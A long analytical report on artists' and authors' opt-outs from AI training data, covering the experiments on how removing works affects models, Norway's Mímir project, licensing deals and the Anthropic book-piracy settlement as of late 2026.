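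Spawning, a start-up founded by artists, built a tool that let people search for their pictures in LAION-5B, the dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images behind Stable Diffusion, and mark them for exclusion. By March 2023 it had collected opt-outs for 80 million images, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). People had marked just over 40,000 of these individually, or about one in 2,000. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock. Together, the opt-outs covered about 1.4% of the dataset.

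Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, had promised to honour the registry when it trained version 3. After the company announced version 3 in early 2024, Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* (2024) stated that Stability had removed the registered images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 and another model, Stable Cascade. If so, this is one of the few demands from artists that have been carried out. Spawning worked with Stability on the removal, so its statement isn't an independent check. Copies of the same images at unregistered addresses could also have stayed in the training data, and people who had downloaded earlier versions of Stable Diffusion could keep using them.

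Programmers had a similar choice. BigCode, an open project that trains models to write code, built a dataset called The Stack from public code repositories, the online folders where programmers keep a project's files. The first version included only code under licences that allow broad reuse. A programmer could enter a user name in an online tool, see which repositories the dataset contained, and ask BigCode to leave them out of the next version. Before the first cut-off, BigCode received nine requests, covering 299 repositories. For the second major version, with a cut-off in November 2023, it removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024).

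These numbers are tiny for a dataset drawn from millions of repositories, even though the tool was not hard to use. Many programmers had probably never heard of it. Others had already chosen a licence that lets strangers reuse their code, so they may not have minded. The larger difference from Spawning is that no company objected on their behalf. If Spawning had relied on individuals alone, its registry would have held about 40,000 images, and Stability could have honoured it with almost no effect on the dataset.

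An organiser with limited time should therefore probably approach the platforms and agencies that host a profession's work before campaigning among individuals. However, a platform may block training on the work of people who would rather be included. Some of the writers Gero and colleagues interviewed were keen to contribute, and under a platform-wide block they would have to notice the setting and reverse it.

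### The case against opt-outs

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who once led Stability AI's audio team, argues in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that opt-out schemes can't be repaired. His music has appeared on social networks, streaming services and publishers' sites, and in other people's recordings, and he considers it almost impossible to opt all of it out.

His main argument is that opt-outs don't reliably cover copies of a work. An opt-out tied to a web address doesn't cover a composer's music in a stranger's video or a screenshot of a journalist's article. An opt-out attached to a file is lost when a platform strips the file's metadata. A central registry would need software that can recognise a composition inside a recording, or dialogue inside a film, and he thinks the software isn't good enough.

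He also objects that developers gain from training while creators have to do the work of opting out and then compete with the resulting models. Few creators manage to opt out. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, 10% did so, although more than 90% of musicians and visual artists in polls he cites wanted payment for training. He concludes that most people don't know they can refuse, or how. Countries use opt-outs for organ donation and pension contributions, but in his view those either do no harm to people who don't respond or give them a clear chance to say no.

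A model may stay in use for years after someone objects, and no opt-out scheme has required a developer to withdraw it. Developers also train new models on text and pictures that older models generated, so an objector's work can influence a model that was not trained on it.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the European opt-out as a compromise that spares developers from negotiating a licence for every item but still lets rights holders refuse. Biga adds that the law can also protect creators after training, because copyright still applies to what a model produces. That gives some protection to a novelist whose paragraphs reappear word for word, but much less to an illustrator whose style reappears, since copyright doesn't generally protect style.

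Low take-up is weaker evidence than Newton-Rex suggests, at least for the web as a whole, because many owners have reasons to stay visible. He seems to be right about artists, because they say they want to refuse, yet most of those with a simple switch haven't used it. But Lawenda's results also show that a platform can raise take-up almost overnight by changing its default, without any change in the law.

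One of his complaints is now partly out of date. He wrote that anyone who opts out of training also drops out of AI-powered search, but OpenAI now uses separate crawlers for the two. AnswerIndex found that 6.7% of leading sites with a readable file blocked OpenAI's search crawler, far fewer than blocked its training crawler, GPTBot. Separating the two is harder with Google, because its AI answers are part of ordinary search. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out from AI search, with answers due in August 2026.

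Newton-Rex would require opt-in consent, but a developer would still have just as much trouble working out who made a picture copied onto a stranger's page. The developer would, however, have to leave out pictures whose makers it can't identify, which an opt-out lets it use. An opt-in would therefore protect the illustrator's 120 stray drawings, but it would also exclude a vast amount of material whose makers don't mind or can't be found. The two sides really disagree about whether the protection justifies that loss, which can't be decided from take-up figures.

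### Law and standards in late 2026

In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Under Article 4, rights holders can reserve their works from this use if they do so expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online. Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural heritage institutions a separate permission for scientific research, which rights holders cannot opt out of. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify reservations and comply with them.

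The law doesn't define what a valid reservation looks like, and national versions differ. Lawenda's comparison shows that Germany accepts only a machine-readable reservation for online works, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia's text sets no form. A plain-language sentence on an illustrator's website might therefore be enough in one country but not in another. In a case about a news monitoring service, a Dutch court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. It is also unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's own decision, and the validity of most opt-outs in the Czech Republic depends on the answer. For now, an illustrator in the EU is safest with a machine-readable opt-out from AI training in general that also names the main crawlers.

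Courts may soon clear up part of this. A German photographer sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while assembling its dataset, and lost in two lower courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice is considering a case between a Hungarian publisher and Google, but may not rule on training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser called the training questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional.

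There is no agreed technical standard either. The Commission opened a consultation on opt-out protocols in December 2025, but by October 2026 it had not published a list of accepted ones. That month Creative Commons told the Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) that developers did not respect existing tools, and proposed a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. In *Copyright & AI* (2026), published on a technology industry site, Wham urged the Commission to support international standards rather than mandate flawed tools. The European Parliament had already called in March for new rules to protect creative works, Euronews reported in *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026).

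The international work happens mainly at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the robots.txt standard. In 2025 it set up a working group on AI preferences to agree on a way to attach those preferences to web content and on a shared vocabulary, so that every crawler interprets "no AI training" the same way. A finished standard would remove developers' excuse that they couldn't understand an objection. It would still be voluntary unless a law such as the AI Act gave it force, and it would not cover copies of a work on other people's pages unless those people used it too.

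The UK has not adopted an opt-out law. Its government had favoured one, but dropped that preference in its March 2026 report on copyright and AI after overwhelming opposition in its consultation, and did not choose another option. Britain's existing exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. A British illustrator therefore doesn't have to file anything to keep her right to refuse commercial training in the UK, although that right may be of little use against a developer that trains its models abroad.

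## What adding or removing work does to a model

An artist who gets her work removed from a dataset wants the next model to stop imitating her, and the developer wants to know how much worse that model will be without her work. Experiments on fairly small models suggest that leaving out one artist's work makes the model almost no worse, but stops the imitation only if the developer also leaves out most of the copies on other people's websites. Leaving out a whole field's work can make the model worse by a larger amount, which depends on the field.

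### How many pictures a model needs

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest number of training images an image generator needs to recognisably imitate a style or a face, which they call the imitation threshold. The direct way to find it would be to train a series of models on more and more of an artist's pictures until one could imitate her, but they estimated that this could cost $10 million for one artist with 100,000 images.

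The study instead compared many artists within the same finished model. If a model imitates most artists who have 300 images in its training data and hardly any who have 100, the threshold for imitation lies between the two. The study used three versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training datasets are public, and four lists of 400 entries each: classical art styles, modern art styles, celebrities and politicians.

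For each entry, the researchers searched the dataset's captions for the name, then used recognition software to discard pictures that didn't show the right face or style. On average, about 60% passed. They generated 1,000 new images per entry, using prompts such as "a painting in the style of" the artist, and used software to score how closely these resembled the training images. They then sorted the entries in each list by their number of training images and used a statistical method to find the first point where the scores jumped.

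| List | Threshold in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Threshold in Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical art styles | 112 images | 185 images |
| Modern art styles | 198 images | 241 images |
| Politicians | 234 images | 369 images |
| Celebrities | 364 images | 527 images |

Verma and colleagues summarize their results as a range of 200 to 600 images and conclude that the models can't imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times. But the upper part of that range comes entirely from faces, and five of their six results for art are below 200. For artists, the relevant range is probably 110 to 240 images.

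The researchers also checked the scores against human judgment. Fifteen people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their verdicts agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time. For art, one expert rated 20 styles and agreed in 95% of cases. The agreement is encouraging, but the art result depends on one person's judgment.

It is not quite true that all styles are about equally easy to learn or that every image contributes equally to training, though the method assumes both. One celebrity had 706 images in the data but appeared alone in only six, and the model imitated her badly. Counts can also be too low when captions use different versions of a name. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa had 19 images under his full name, yet the model imitated him well, apparently because another 15,850 had captions that used only "Mossa". To count her own pictures in a dataset accurately, an artist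 would need to search for every version of her name.

### Removing 1,000 pictures

Suppose an artist has 1,000 images in a dataset, 400 of them from her own website. She opts the site out, and the developer includes her remaining 600 images when it trains its next model. The model will probably still imitate her, because 600 is at the top of the published range of thresholds and far above every threshold for art.

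She needs another 360 images removed, or 60% of the copies on other people's sites, to get below the highest art threshold, 241, and 489 removed to get below the lowest, 112. The illustrator in the previous section, who attached an objection to 450 of her 700 files, would also still be just above the highest threshold, with 250 left. Her case may be a little better than it looks, because many of the 250 are copies of the same drawings, and a model probably learns less from them than from 250 different ones.

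The developer would lose little from any of this. The smaller of the two datasets held 2.3 billion images, so 1,000 images are fewer than one in every two million.

Even if she succeeds, she has only stopped people from getting her style by typing her name into that model. Techniques such as DreamBooth and Imagic adapt a finished model to a new subject from a handful of examples, and users have applied the same kind of tuning to styles. Verma and colleagues note that their threshold doesn't cover either technique. Many image generators now accept reference pictures along with the request. In both cases, the model can draw because it was trained on millions of other people's pictures, so removing hers can't prevent the imitation.

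The threshold therefore measures how hard it is to imitate an artist casually. If an artist falls below it, an imitator has to find some of her pictures and give them to the model. That will put off some users and makes the copying a deliberate act by a particular person, but it won't stop a publisher who wants her style without paying her.

### What opted-out websites are worth to a developer

Developers can easily do without one artist's pictures, but they worry about losing thousands of publishers at once. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) measures how that loss affects language models. It defines the data compliance gap as the difference in test scores between a model trained on a full dataset and an otherwise identical model trained on the same dataset without the websites that have opted out of AI crawling.

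Researchers took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site whose robots.txt blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the filtered text averaged 42.8 and the model trained on the full text averaged 42.5. Without one of those tests, the full-text model would lead by 0.3 points, so both differences look like noise.

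The researchers then removed another 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole news industry had opted out, and the average was 42.6. They think the model picked up the same facts from republished articles and other sources. Copies had survived the first round of filtering. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with a page on the New York Times website. Without the opted-out sites, 0.267% still did, about three quarters as many.

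The opt-outs did hurt performance in narrower areas. The model trained without the opted-out sites was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead it.

The loss was clearest in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from sites that allowed it, then continued its training with or without the major medical sites that had opted out. With those sites included, its score on questions drawn from biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back news sites, or mathematics and science sites, produced no consistent gain.

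A gap of about two points is modest, and part of it may reflect the amount of data, since the medical sites supplied around 10 billion tokens and the news sites 1 billion. In a shorter training run, including the medical sites did not improve the score on biomedical research questions. I still expect substitutes to be scarcer in medicine, because fewer people republish a clinical trial than a news story.

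The finding about news makes it hard for developers to argue that respecting opt-outs would ruin their models, and Fan and colleagues recommend that they comply. But a newspaper has little bargaining power if a developer can do without the entire news industry. Medical publishers may have more, although doctors often don't control the rights to the articles they write.

### Norway's Mímir experiment

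Norway ran the most direct test of how much a profession's work adds to a model. In November 2023 the country's rights holders' organisation demanded that the government arrange compensation for the use of its members' material in training, according to the National Library of Norway's *Mimirprosjektet teknisk rapport* (2024). The Ministry of Culture and Equality responded by asking the library for evidence that could inform a payment scheme. The library set up the Mímir project with two universities, and the rights holders agreed to let it use their works for the experiment.

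The library was well placed to do this because publishers must deposit their works with it. It had digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built two datasets. The base dataset had 40 billion words from websites, government reports, and books and newspapers that were free to use. The extended one had 82 billion, including 18 billion from protected books and 9 billion from protected newspapers. The remaining 15 billion extra words were mostly foreign-language text and computer code, which the team added to keep the mix of languages constant. Comparing the datasets therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the protected works.

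The team trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters:

- Four core models. The team trained one on each dataset from scratch, and one on each dataset starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model that had learned mainly from English.
- Nine models that tested one kind of material each. The team took the from-scratch base model and trained it further on, for example, only newspapers or only fiction.
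- Four versions of the core models with extra training on nearly 5,000 instructions and answers written by research assistants.

They tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills such as summarising, translating and reading comprehension, and totalled the scores. The table shows how much each addition raised or lowered the total compared with the base model trained from scratch.

| Material added | Change in total score |
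|---|---|
| Extended dataset | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Translated books | −1.07% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

Newspapers helped about twice as much as non-fiction. Fiction seemed to do slight harm, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The model with added fiction scored lower on five skills, including summarising and translation, but higher on the other four. It did best of all on variety and readability, where it beat the base model by 7.83%. None of the 28 tasks tested creative writing or the understanding of plots, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of this kind.

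The design may also have put fiction at a disadvantage. Each of the nine models got the same amount of further training, but the fiction collection had only 5.3 billion words, compared with 9 billion for newspapers and 12.4 billion for non-fiction. The fiction model must have trained on the same novels more often. The study also had no control model trained for longer on the base data, so some of each gain or loss may come from the extra training itself.

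For commercial developers, the most important result is that the benefit nearly vanished when the team started from Mistral 7B. The total was 480.28 with the base dataset and 482.98 with the extended one, a gain of 0.6%. Training on instructions also shrank the benefit for models trained from scratch, from 6.7% to 2.9%.

De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B may have already learned from so much text that more of it made little difference, or that its developer may have already used similar Norwegian material. The second explanation is possible, since researchers found works by 27 Norwegian authors, including Jo Nesbø, in a dataset used for Meta's Llama and other models (Digi.no, *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI*, 2026). But nobody outside Mistral knows what its model learned from, and 27 authors are very few compared with the roughly 490,000 books in Mímir, so the amount of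 earlier training seems the more likely reason.

### Paying novelists by measured contribution

If Norway had paid each group according to these scores, novelists would have received nothing or, if their negative score were taken literally, would have owed the developer money.

The scores don't determine a fair division among the other groups either. Newspapers alone add 6.37%, and non-fiction then adds only 0.15 points. In the reverse order, non-fiction adds 3.22% and newspapers another 3.30 points. Each group looks much less valuable when its text is added second, because the model learns some of the same things from both.

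The Shapley value, a standard remedy from game theory, averages each group's contribution over every possible order of adding the groups. Newspapers would get (6.37 + 3.30) / 2 = 4.84 points and non-fiction (3.22 + 0.15) / 2 = 1.69. From a fund of 45 million Norwegian kroner (NOK), they would receive about NOK 33 million and NOK 12 million. The method requires a model for every combination of groups, so two groups take four models and ten take 1,024. Training just one of Mímir's nine add-on models took at least 4,800 hours of processor time.

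For novelists, a better objection than the cost is that whoever picks the tests decides who gets paid. A test of plot or dialogue might have put fiction at the top. The scores also don't measure what each group stands to lose. Fiction most clearly improved the variety of the model's prose, which makes the model a stronger competitor to novelists. Paying by general test scores could therefore give novelists the least for the improvement that puts them most at risk.

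Novelists might not do well under the obvious alternative, payment by use. Kopinor, the Norwegian collecting society for writers and publishers, divides most of its money from photocopying and similar uses according to surveys of what people copy. Its annual report, *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), shows NOK 81.3 million going to the association of non-fiction writers and translators, and NOK 3.4 million to Den norske Forfatterforening, an association of literary authors. Other associations for fiction also received small sums.

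### What Norway has done since

The experiment changed the negotiations before it was finished. When the team shared its results, some rights holders demanded a new reading of the agreements under which the library had been using their newspapers. The library had planned to publish its base models, but instead it removed about 1 billion words of the disputed newspapers, then trained and published new models. These performed about as well as the original ones.

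The government then asked the library to negotiate for the right to publish models trained on protected works. The talks ran separately for newspapers and books. In December 2025 the library and Kopinor signed a deal for newspapers, set out in Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026). The agreement cites Mímir as proof that protected works have substantial value, but the library pays a flat NOK 45 million a year, adjusted for inflation, rather than an amount based on the works' measured contribution.

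Rights holders can exclude their works only from future training, and ending the agreement does not affect models the library has already released. The library can renegotiate or leave if so many rights holders withdraw that the remaining text is no longer representative. This gives newspapers some collective power, because a mass withdrawal could reopen the deal even though one small paper's withdrawal would change nothing. The library's licence also forbids using the models for services that mainly replace the newspapers (Nasjonalbiblioteket, 2026).

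The library released the first models under the deal on 10 August 2026, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere* reported that Kopinor included the NOK 45 million in its September payments. For newspapers, the government adopted the demand and the library has carried it out. It is less clear how much of the money will reach individual journalists.

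Kopinor and the library have settled the terms for books, but the government's budget proposal for 2027, presented on 7 October, funded only the second year of the newspaper deal, leaving no money for book authors. *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an opinion piece by Kopinor and associations of publishers and non-fiction writers, accuses the culture minister of abandoning her own project halfway. It argues that books offer long, connected texts and complex reasoning that newspapers lack. That may be true, but Mímir gives the argument limited support, since adding non-fiction brought almost no improvement once the training data included newspapers. The piece also cites Mímir as evidence that books improve models but doesn't mention the result for fiction.

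### From small models to large ones

Leading models are far larger than any in these experiments, so the effects could be larger or smaller for them. Larger models usually train on much more text, which makes any one source easier to replace. Mímir's results with Mistral 7B offer some support for this. But larger models also memorize more of their training text, including rare details, so removing a source may affect them more.

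The small models were poorly suited to detecting that second kind of loss, because they scored barely above guessing and so their scores could not fall much. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles, on which guessing would score 25%. Their model trained on the full data scored 28.9%, and the one trained without opted-out sites scored 27.5%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 89.8%. The researchers also considered their models too small to test reasoning in mathematics and science.

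I therefore trust the near-zero gap for general knowledge more than a claim that large models lose nothing from opt-outs. The biomedical gap could well be wider in a large model, though nobody has shown this. Mímir's ranking of newspapers above fiction is even less certain, because it depends on the tests as well as the size of the model.

The imitation threshold is the hardest result to apply to other models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 needed more images than the earlier versions. Verma and colleagues attribute this to a different component for processing prompts, and they don't claim that their numbers hold for other models. Their method also needs a public training dataset, so an artist can't use it on a commercial generator whose developer keeps the data secret. She can still enter her name as a prompt and look at the images it generates.

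## Licensing work for training

A developer that can manage without an illustrator's drawings has little reason to pay her much for them. Developers do pay for large collections, partly to get clean copies and partly to avoid lawsuits. They usually buy from a company that controls thousands of works, and the people who made those works may get a choice, a payment, both or neither.

| Licence | Who gives permission | Price | Limits on use | What the worker gets |
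|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSparx music library, to Stability AI | The library, unless a musician opts out | A share of profits | Training Stability AI's music models | Part of that share |
| HarperCollins non-fiction, to an undisclosed company | Each author | $5,000 a book | Three years, with limits on verbatim output | $2,500 a book |
| STIM's licence for Swedish music | Members who opt in | A fee and a share of revenue | One version of a model; television, radio, advertising and film cost extra | A share that depends partly on how many of their works the developer uses |
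| UK collective licence for text | Publishers, in the first stage | Quoted to each developer | Training, fine-tuning or retrieval, as the publisher chooses | Payment through collecting societies |
| Ethovox's voice model | Each voice actor | Under union terms | Uses the actor has agreed to | Payment; some voice actors also own the company |

### Deals made over contributors' heads

The academic publishers Wiley and Taylor & Francis have both signed multimillion-dollar agreements with AI companies, according to Publishers Weekly's *An AI Licensing Primer for Book Publishers* (2024). A publisher that already controls the necessary rights doesn't have to ask each author, and the author's share depends on a contract she may have signed before language models existed. Staff journalists usually have even less bargaining power, because their employer owns what they write. News Corp reached a reported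 $250 million agreement covering Wall Street Journal content, according to Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024). It would not normally have needed its reporters' permission.

Stability AI trained its first Stable Audio models entirely on the catalogue of AudioSparx, a library of stock music by independent musicians. DailyAI's *Stable Audio produces hi-fidelity AI-generated music* put the catalogue at around 800,000 tracks. AudioSparx gave its contributors the limited choice of opting out, which Stability AI's *Training data* states was open to every artist. The roughly 90% who did not opt out share in the profits, though some may have missed the offer.

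The payments may be very small. If the musicians' share of the profits came to $1 million in a year, and AudioSparx divided it equally among 800,000 tracks, each track would earn $1.25. A musician with 50 tracks would get $62.50.

The musician Anders Manga disputes that AudioSparx had the right to include him. He sued in December 2025, and Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* reports his allegation that the training breached a licensing agreement that predated generative AI. He also alleges that he had left AudioSparx and opted out of the deal in 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musician Anders Manga (Jerry Anders) files pro se copyright complaint* (2025). Stability AI had released two versions of Stable Audio by then.

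Stability AI has since made it easier for musicians to find out whether it used their work. According to Stability AI's *Stable Audio vs. competitors*, the company published attribution for 1,278,902 training recordings, some from AudioSparx and some from Freesound, a site for openly licensed sounds. Few developers disclose as much. But anyone can download three of the four Stable Audio 3.0 models, so a musician who opts out now can't change the copies people already have.

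### Offers that an author can refuse

In November 2024 HarperCollins began asking some authors for permission to license selected older non-fiction books for training. Publishers Weekly reported a fee of $5,000 per book for a three-year license, split equally between author and publisher. The author's half would not count against her royalties. The buyer agreed to limit verbatim reproduction and not to train on pirated content. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, but Bloomberg reported that it was Microsoft.

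An author with ten eligible books would receive $25,000, which Mary Rasenberger, the head of the Authors Guild, called "meaningful money". An author with one book would get $2,500, or about $830 a year, before her agent's commission.

Early reactions were mostly wary. Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, said most of his authors were uneasy, mainly because they did not know who the buyer was. Daniel Kibblesmith, who received an offer for a children's picture book, posted the offer online with the comment "Abominable." HarperCollins's announcement came too early to show how many authors would accept.

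Agents also worried that the deal would set a precedent. Their association reminded them that an early royalty rate for e-books had quickly become the industry standard, and asked what a publisher should earn for merely administering a licence. Rasenberger had doubts about the equal split too, but said HarperCollins had agreed that the deal was a one-off.

Some record companies have promised their artists a similar choice. Universal Music Group sued the music generator Udio, then settled by licensing its catalogue and letting artists opt in, according to Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. Warner Music Group made a similar deal. Artists can refuse, but the companies negotiated the terms.

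### Collective licences

Small publishers and individual authors rarely get such offers. Serena Dederding of Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) told a committee of the UK Parliament that direct deals tend to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers or media organisations. A collecting society can offer many small catalogues as one package, which saves the developer thousands of negotiations.

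The CLA developed such a licence with its two member bodies, one representing publishers and the other authors. The Guardian's *Collective licence to ensure UK authors get paid* (2025) reported in April that it would be available that summer, but the first stage did not open until 2026. In that stage, publishers can opt in. Wiggin explains that they choose which works to offer and whether developers may use them for training, for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or for retrieval, in which a model looks up a text while answering. The CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* offers developers protection against third-party infringement claims but lists no price.

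Most members of the authors' society welcomed a collective licence in its survey, but no one could show them a price at the time. An author whose publisher wants to join should ask whether she can keep individual books out, because her publisher's opt-in is not the same as her own.

The Swedish society STIM, which represents more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, launched a music licence in September 2025. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* describes how it works. Members register their works with Sureel, a start-up that tracks how music influences a model's output. Developers cannot train on registered works unless the rights holders opt in. Each licence covers one version of a model, so a developer needs a new licence for the next version.

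Simon Gozzi of STIM told Euronews (2025) that artists would receive an "upfront value" for training and further returns that rise with demand for the service. To divide those further returns, Sureel's software estimates what percentage of each output came from each training work. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* presents this as making revenue auditable. But the method is proprietary, so a songwriter who thinks her percentage is too low would have trouble checking it. The developer must also build the software into training from the start, so it can't be used with models that already exist.

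The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up, and STIM limited the repertoire during the pilot. No payment figures were available at launch. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* cites a 2025 EU Council questionnaire that found collecting societies rarely licensed works for AI training.

### A model company owned by voice actors

Voice actors own and manage Ethovox, which is building a general-purpose voice model. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, announced that Ethovox had accepted its terms on informed consent, compensation and control over the use of a performer's voice. Actors can choose whether to take part, and the union published a sample agreement for them to read first.

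Owners who have worked as voice actors may understand better than a technology company what contributors would object to. But they still have to sell synthetic speech, and they gain by paying less for recordings, so the union's terms matter even when voice actors run the company. The announcement gave no rate of pay and did not promise contributors a share in the company or a vote on how it uses the model. Actors who never contributed may also lose work to the model, and they have no contract with Ethovox.

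### What Anthropic paid after copying

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for past copying to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over pirated books. It had downloaded the books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that the piracy was not. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the class action covered only the piracy. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

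Most of the pirated books did not qualify. Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* gives an estimate of seven million works in the two libraries, but the final list had 482,460, about 7%. A book needed a standard identification number and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to precede Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication. These rules probably excluded many authors outside the United States, where registration is less common. Some American authors were excluded because their publishers had failed to register their books, and Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for the failure.

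Rights holders claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%, far above the roughly 10% that the Guild says is usual in class actions. That figure doesn't show how many authors approved of the settlement or even filed a claim, because one claim from a publisher was enough to trigger payment to the author as well. Authors who disliked the terms also had a reason to claim, because they gave up the same right to sue whether or not they claimed, unless they had excluded themselves by February 2026.

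The first instalment was $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total, which implies a full payment of about $3,150. Payments were due to start in the week of 23 November 2026.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1.5 billion |
| After lawyers' fees, costs and reserves | About $1.38 billion |
| Each claimed work, including interest | About $3,150 |
| Author's half under the default split | About $1,575 |
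| Each of two co-authors | About $790 |

The second row assumes that the court allowed the costs and reserve listed in the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.56 million, which added roughly $195 per work. The number of claims made a larger difference. If nobody had filed after the lawyers' count in mid-March 2026, each work would have received about $4,876.

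The equal split also concentrates the money among publishers with many books. An author with one book gets about $1,575, while a publisher with 10,000 claimed books gets about $15.75 million. Authors who own all their rights, including many who self-publish, keep the full $3,150. Textbook authors had no default split, so their share depended on their contracts. Macmillan later moved its educational books to 50%, according to TAA's *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works*.

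The settlement gave authors no control over later training. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that class members gave up only claims about copying up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over later conduct or over what Claude, Anthropic's model, produces. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain a model. The company says neither pirate library was in the training data for any language model it released commercially. The settlement makes piracy expensive but sets no price for permission to train. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer could buy one copy of a novel and train on it without paying the author anything more.

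### Training without a licence in late 2026

Courts have not settled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. In the United States, Alsup's ruling favoured developers, but the court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* rejected fair use for training, and the case went to appeal, according to the newsletter tahoor. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reported that the photo agency Getty's American suit against Stability AI survived a motion to dismiss in April 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) lists newer cases, such as Elsevier's against Meta and Hachette's against Google. Britain's High Court largely rejected Getty's copyright claims in November 2025, but Getty had already dropped its claim about training, so the ruling doesn't establish that developers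 may train there without a licence. In the EU, whether developers need permission depends on whether the rights holder has validly opted out. A Danish appeal court held in May 2026 that a plain-language notice on a website was not machine-readable enough, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*. German judges have held OpenAI liable in a case brought by the music society GEMA, which shows that a developer can face liability for reproducing protected work in its outputs even where the law permits some training.

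### A say, or only a payment?

An Indian government working paper of December 2025 proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted content they had accessed lawfully, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025). Rights holders would receive payment but could not opt out. Norway's newspaper deal, by contrast, lets rights holders exclude their works from future training.

Rasenberger argues that, besides paying authors, HarperCollins acknowledged by asking them first that the right to license a book for AI belongs to its author, and that each such deal helps make licensing the norm. Gottlieb doubted that authors would have much control after three years, since a developer can't simply untrain a model. Rasenberger is right about the stage before training, when authors have a real choice, and Gottlieb is right about the stage afterwards, when authors can influence the model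 only through terms the developer has already accepted.

Her choice may also have little effect on the product. The experiments on opted-out websites suggest that a developer can usually replace one author's books, so refusing protects her principles and her own text more than her market. The owner of a large catalogue has more influence. Udio switched off downloads on 30 October 2025, the day after Universal announced its deal. Stability AI, a competitor with an interest in making the connection, links the restriction to the licensing settlements. If that is right, a licence changed what every Udio user could do with a song. But a record company negotiated that licence, and musicians who used Udio for their own work lost the ability to download it.

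Whether professionals gain similar influence depends on a few contract terms:

- **Purpose.** STIM's developers need separate licences before anyone can use generated music in television, radio, advertising or film. This matters to a composer who earns her living from commercials, because it prevents a cheap training licence from also opening that market. The UK scheme lets publishers separate training from retrieval, but permission to train a general-purpose model may still cover many kinds of competing work.
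- **Imitation.** HarperCollins's buyer agreed to limit verbatim text. That protects an author's sentences but would still allow a new book in her manner. A ban on imitation would have to name the forbidden result, such as a story written "in the style of" a contributor, and state whether it also covers requests that describe her style without naming her.
- **Expiry.** A three-year term may mean that the developer must stop training new models on a book, or that it must also withdraw the models it has already trained. The contract has to specify which. STIM's limit of one model version is easier to enforce, because the developer must return for permission before each new version.
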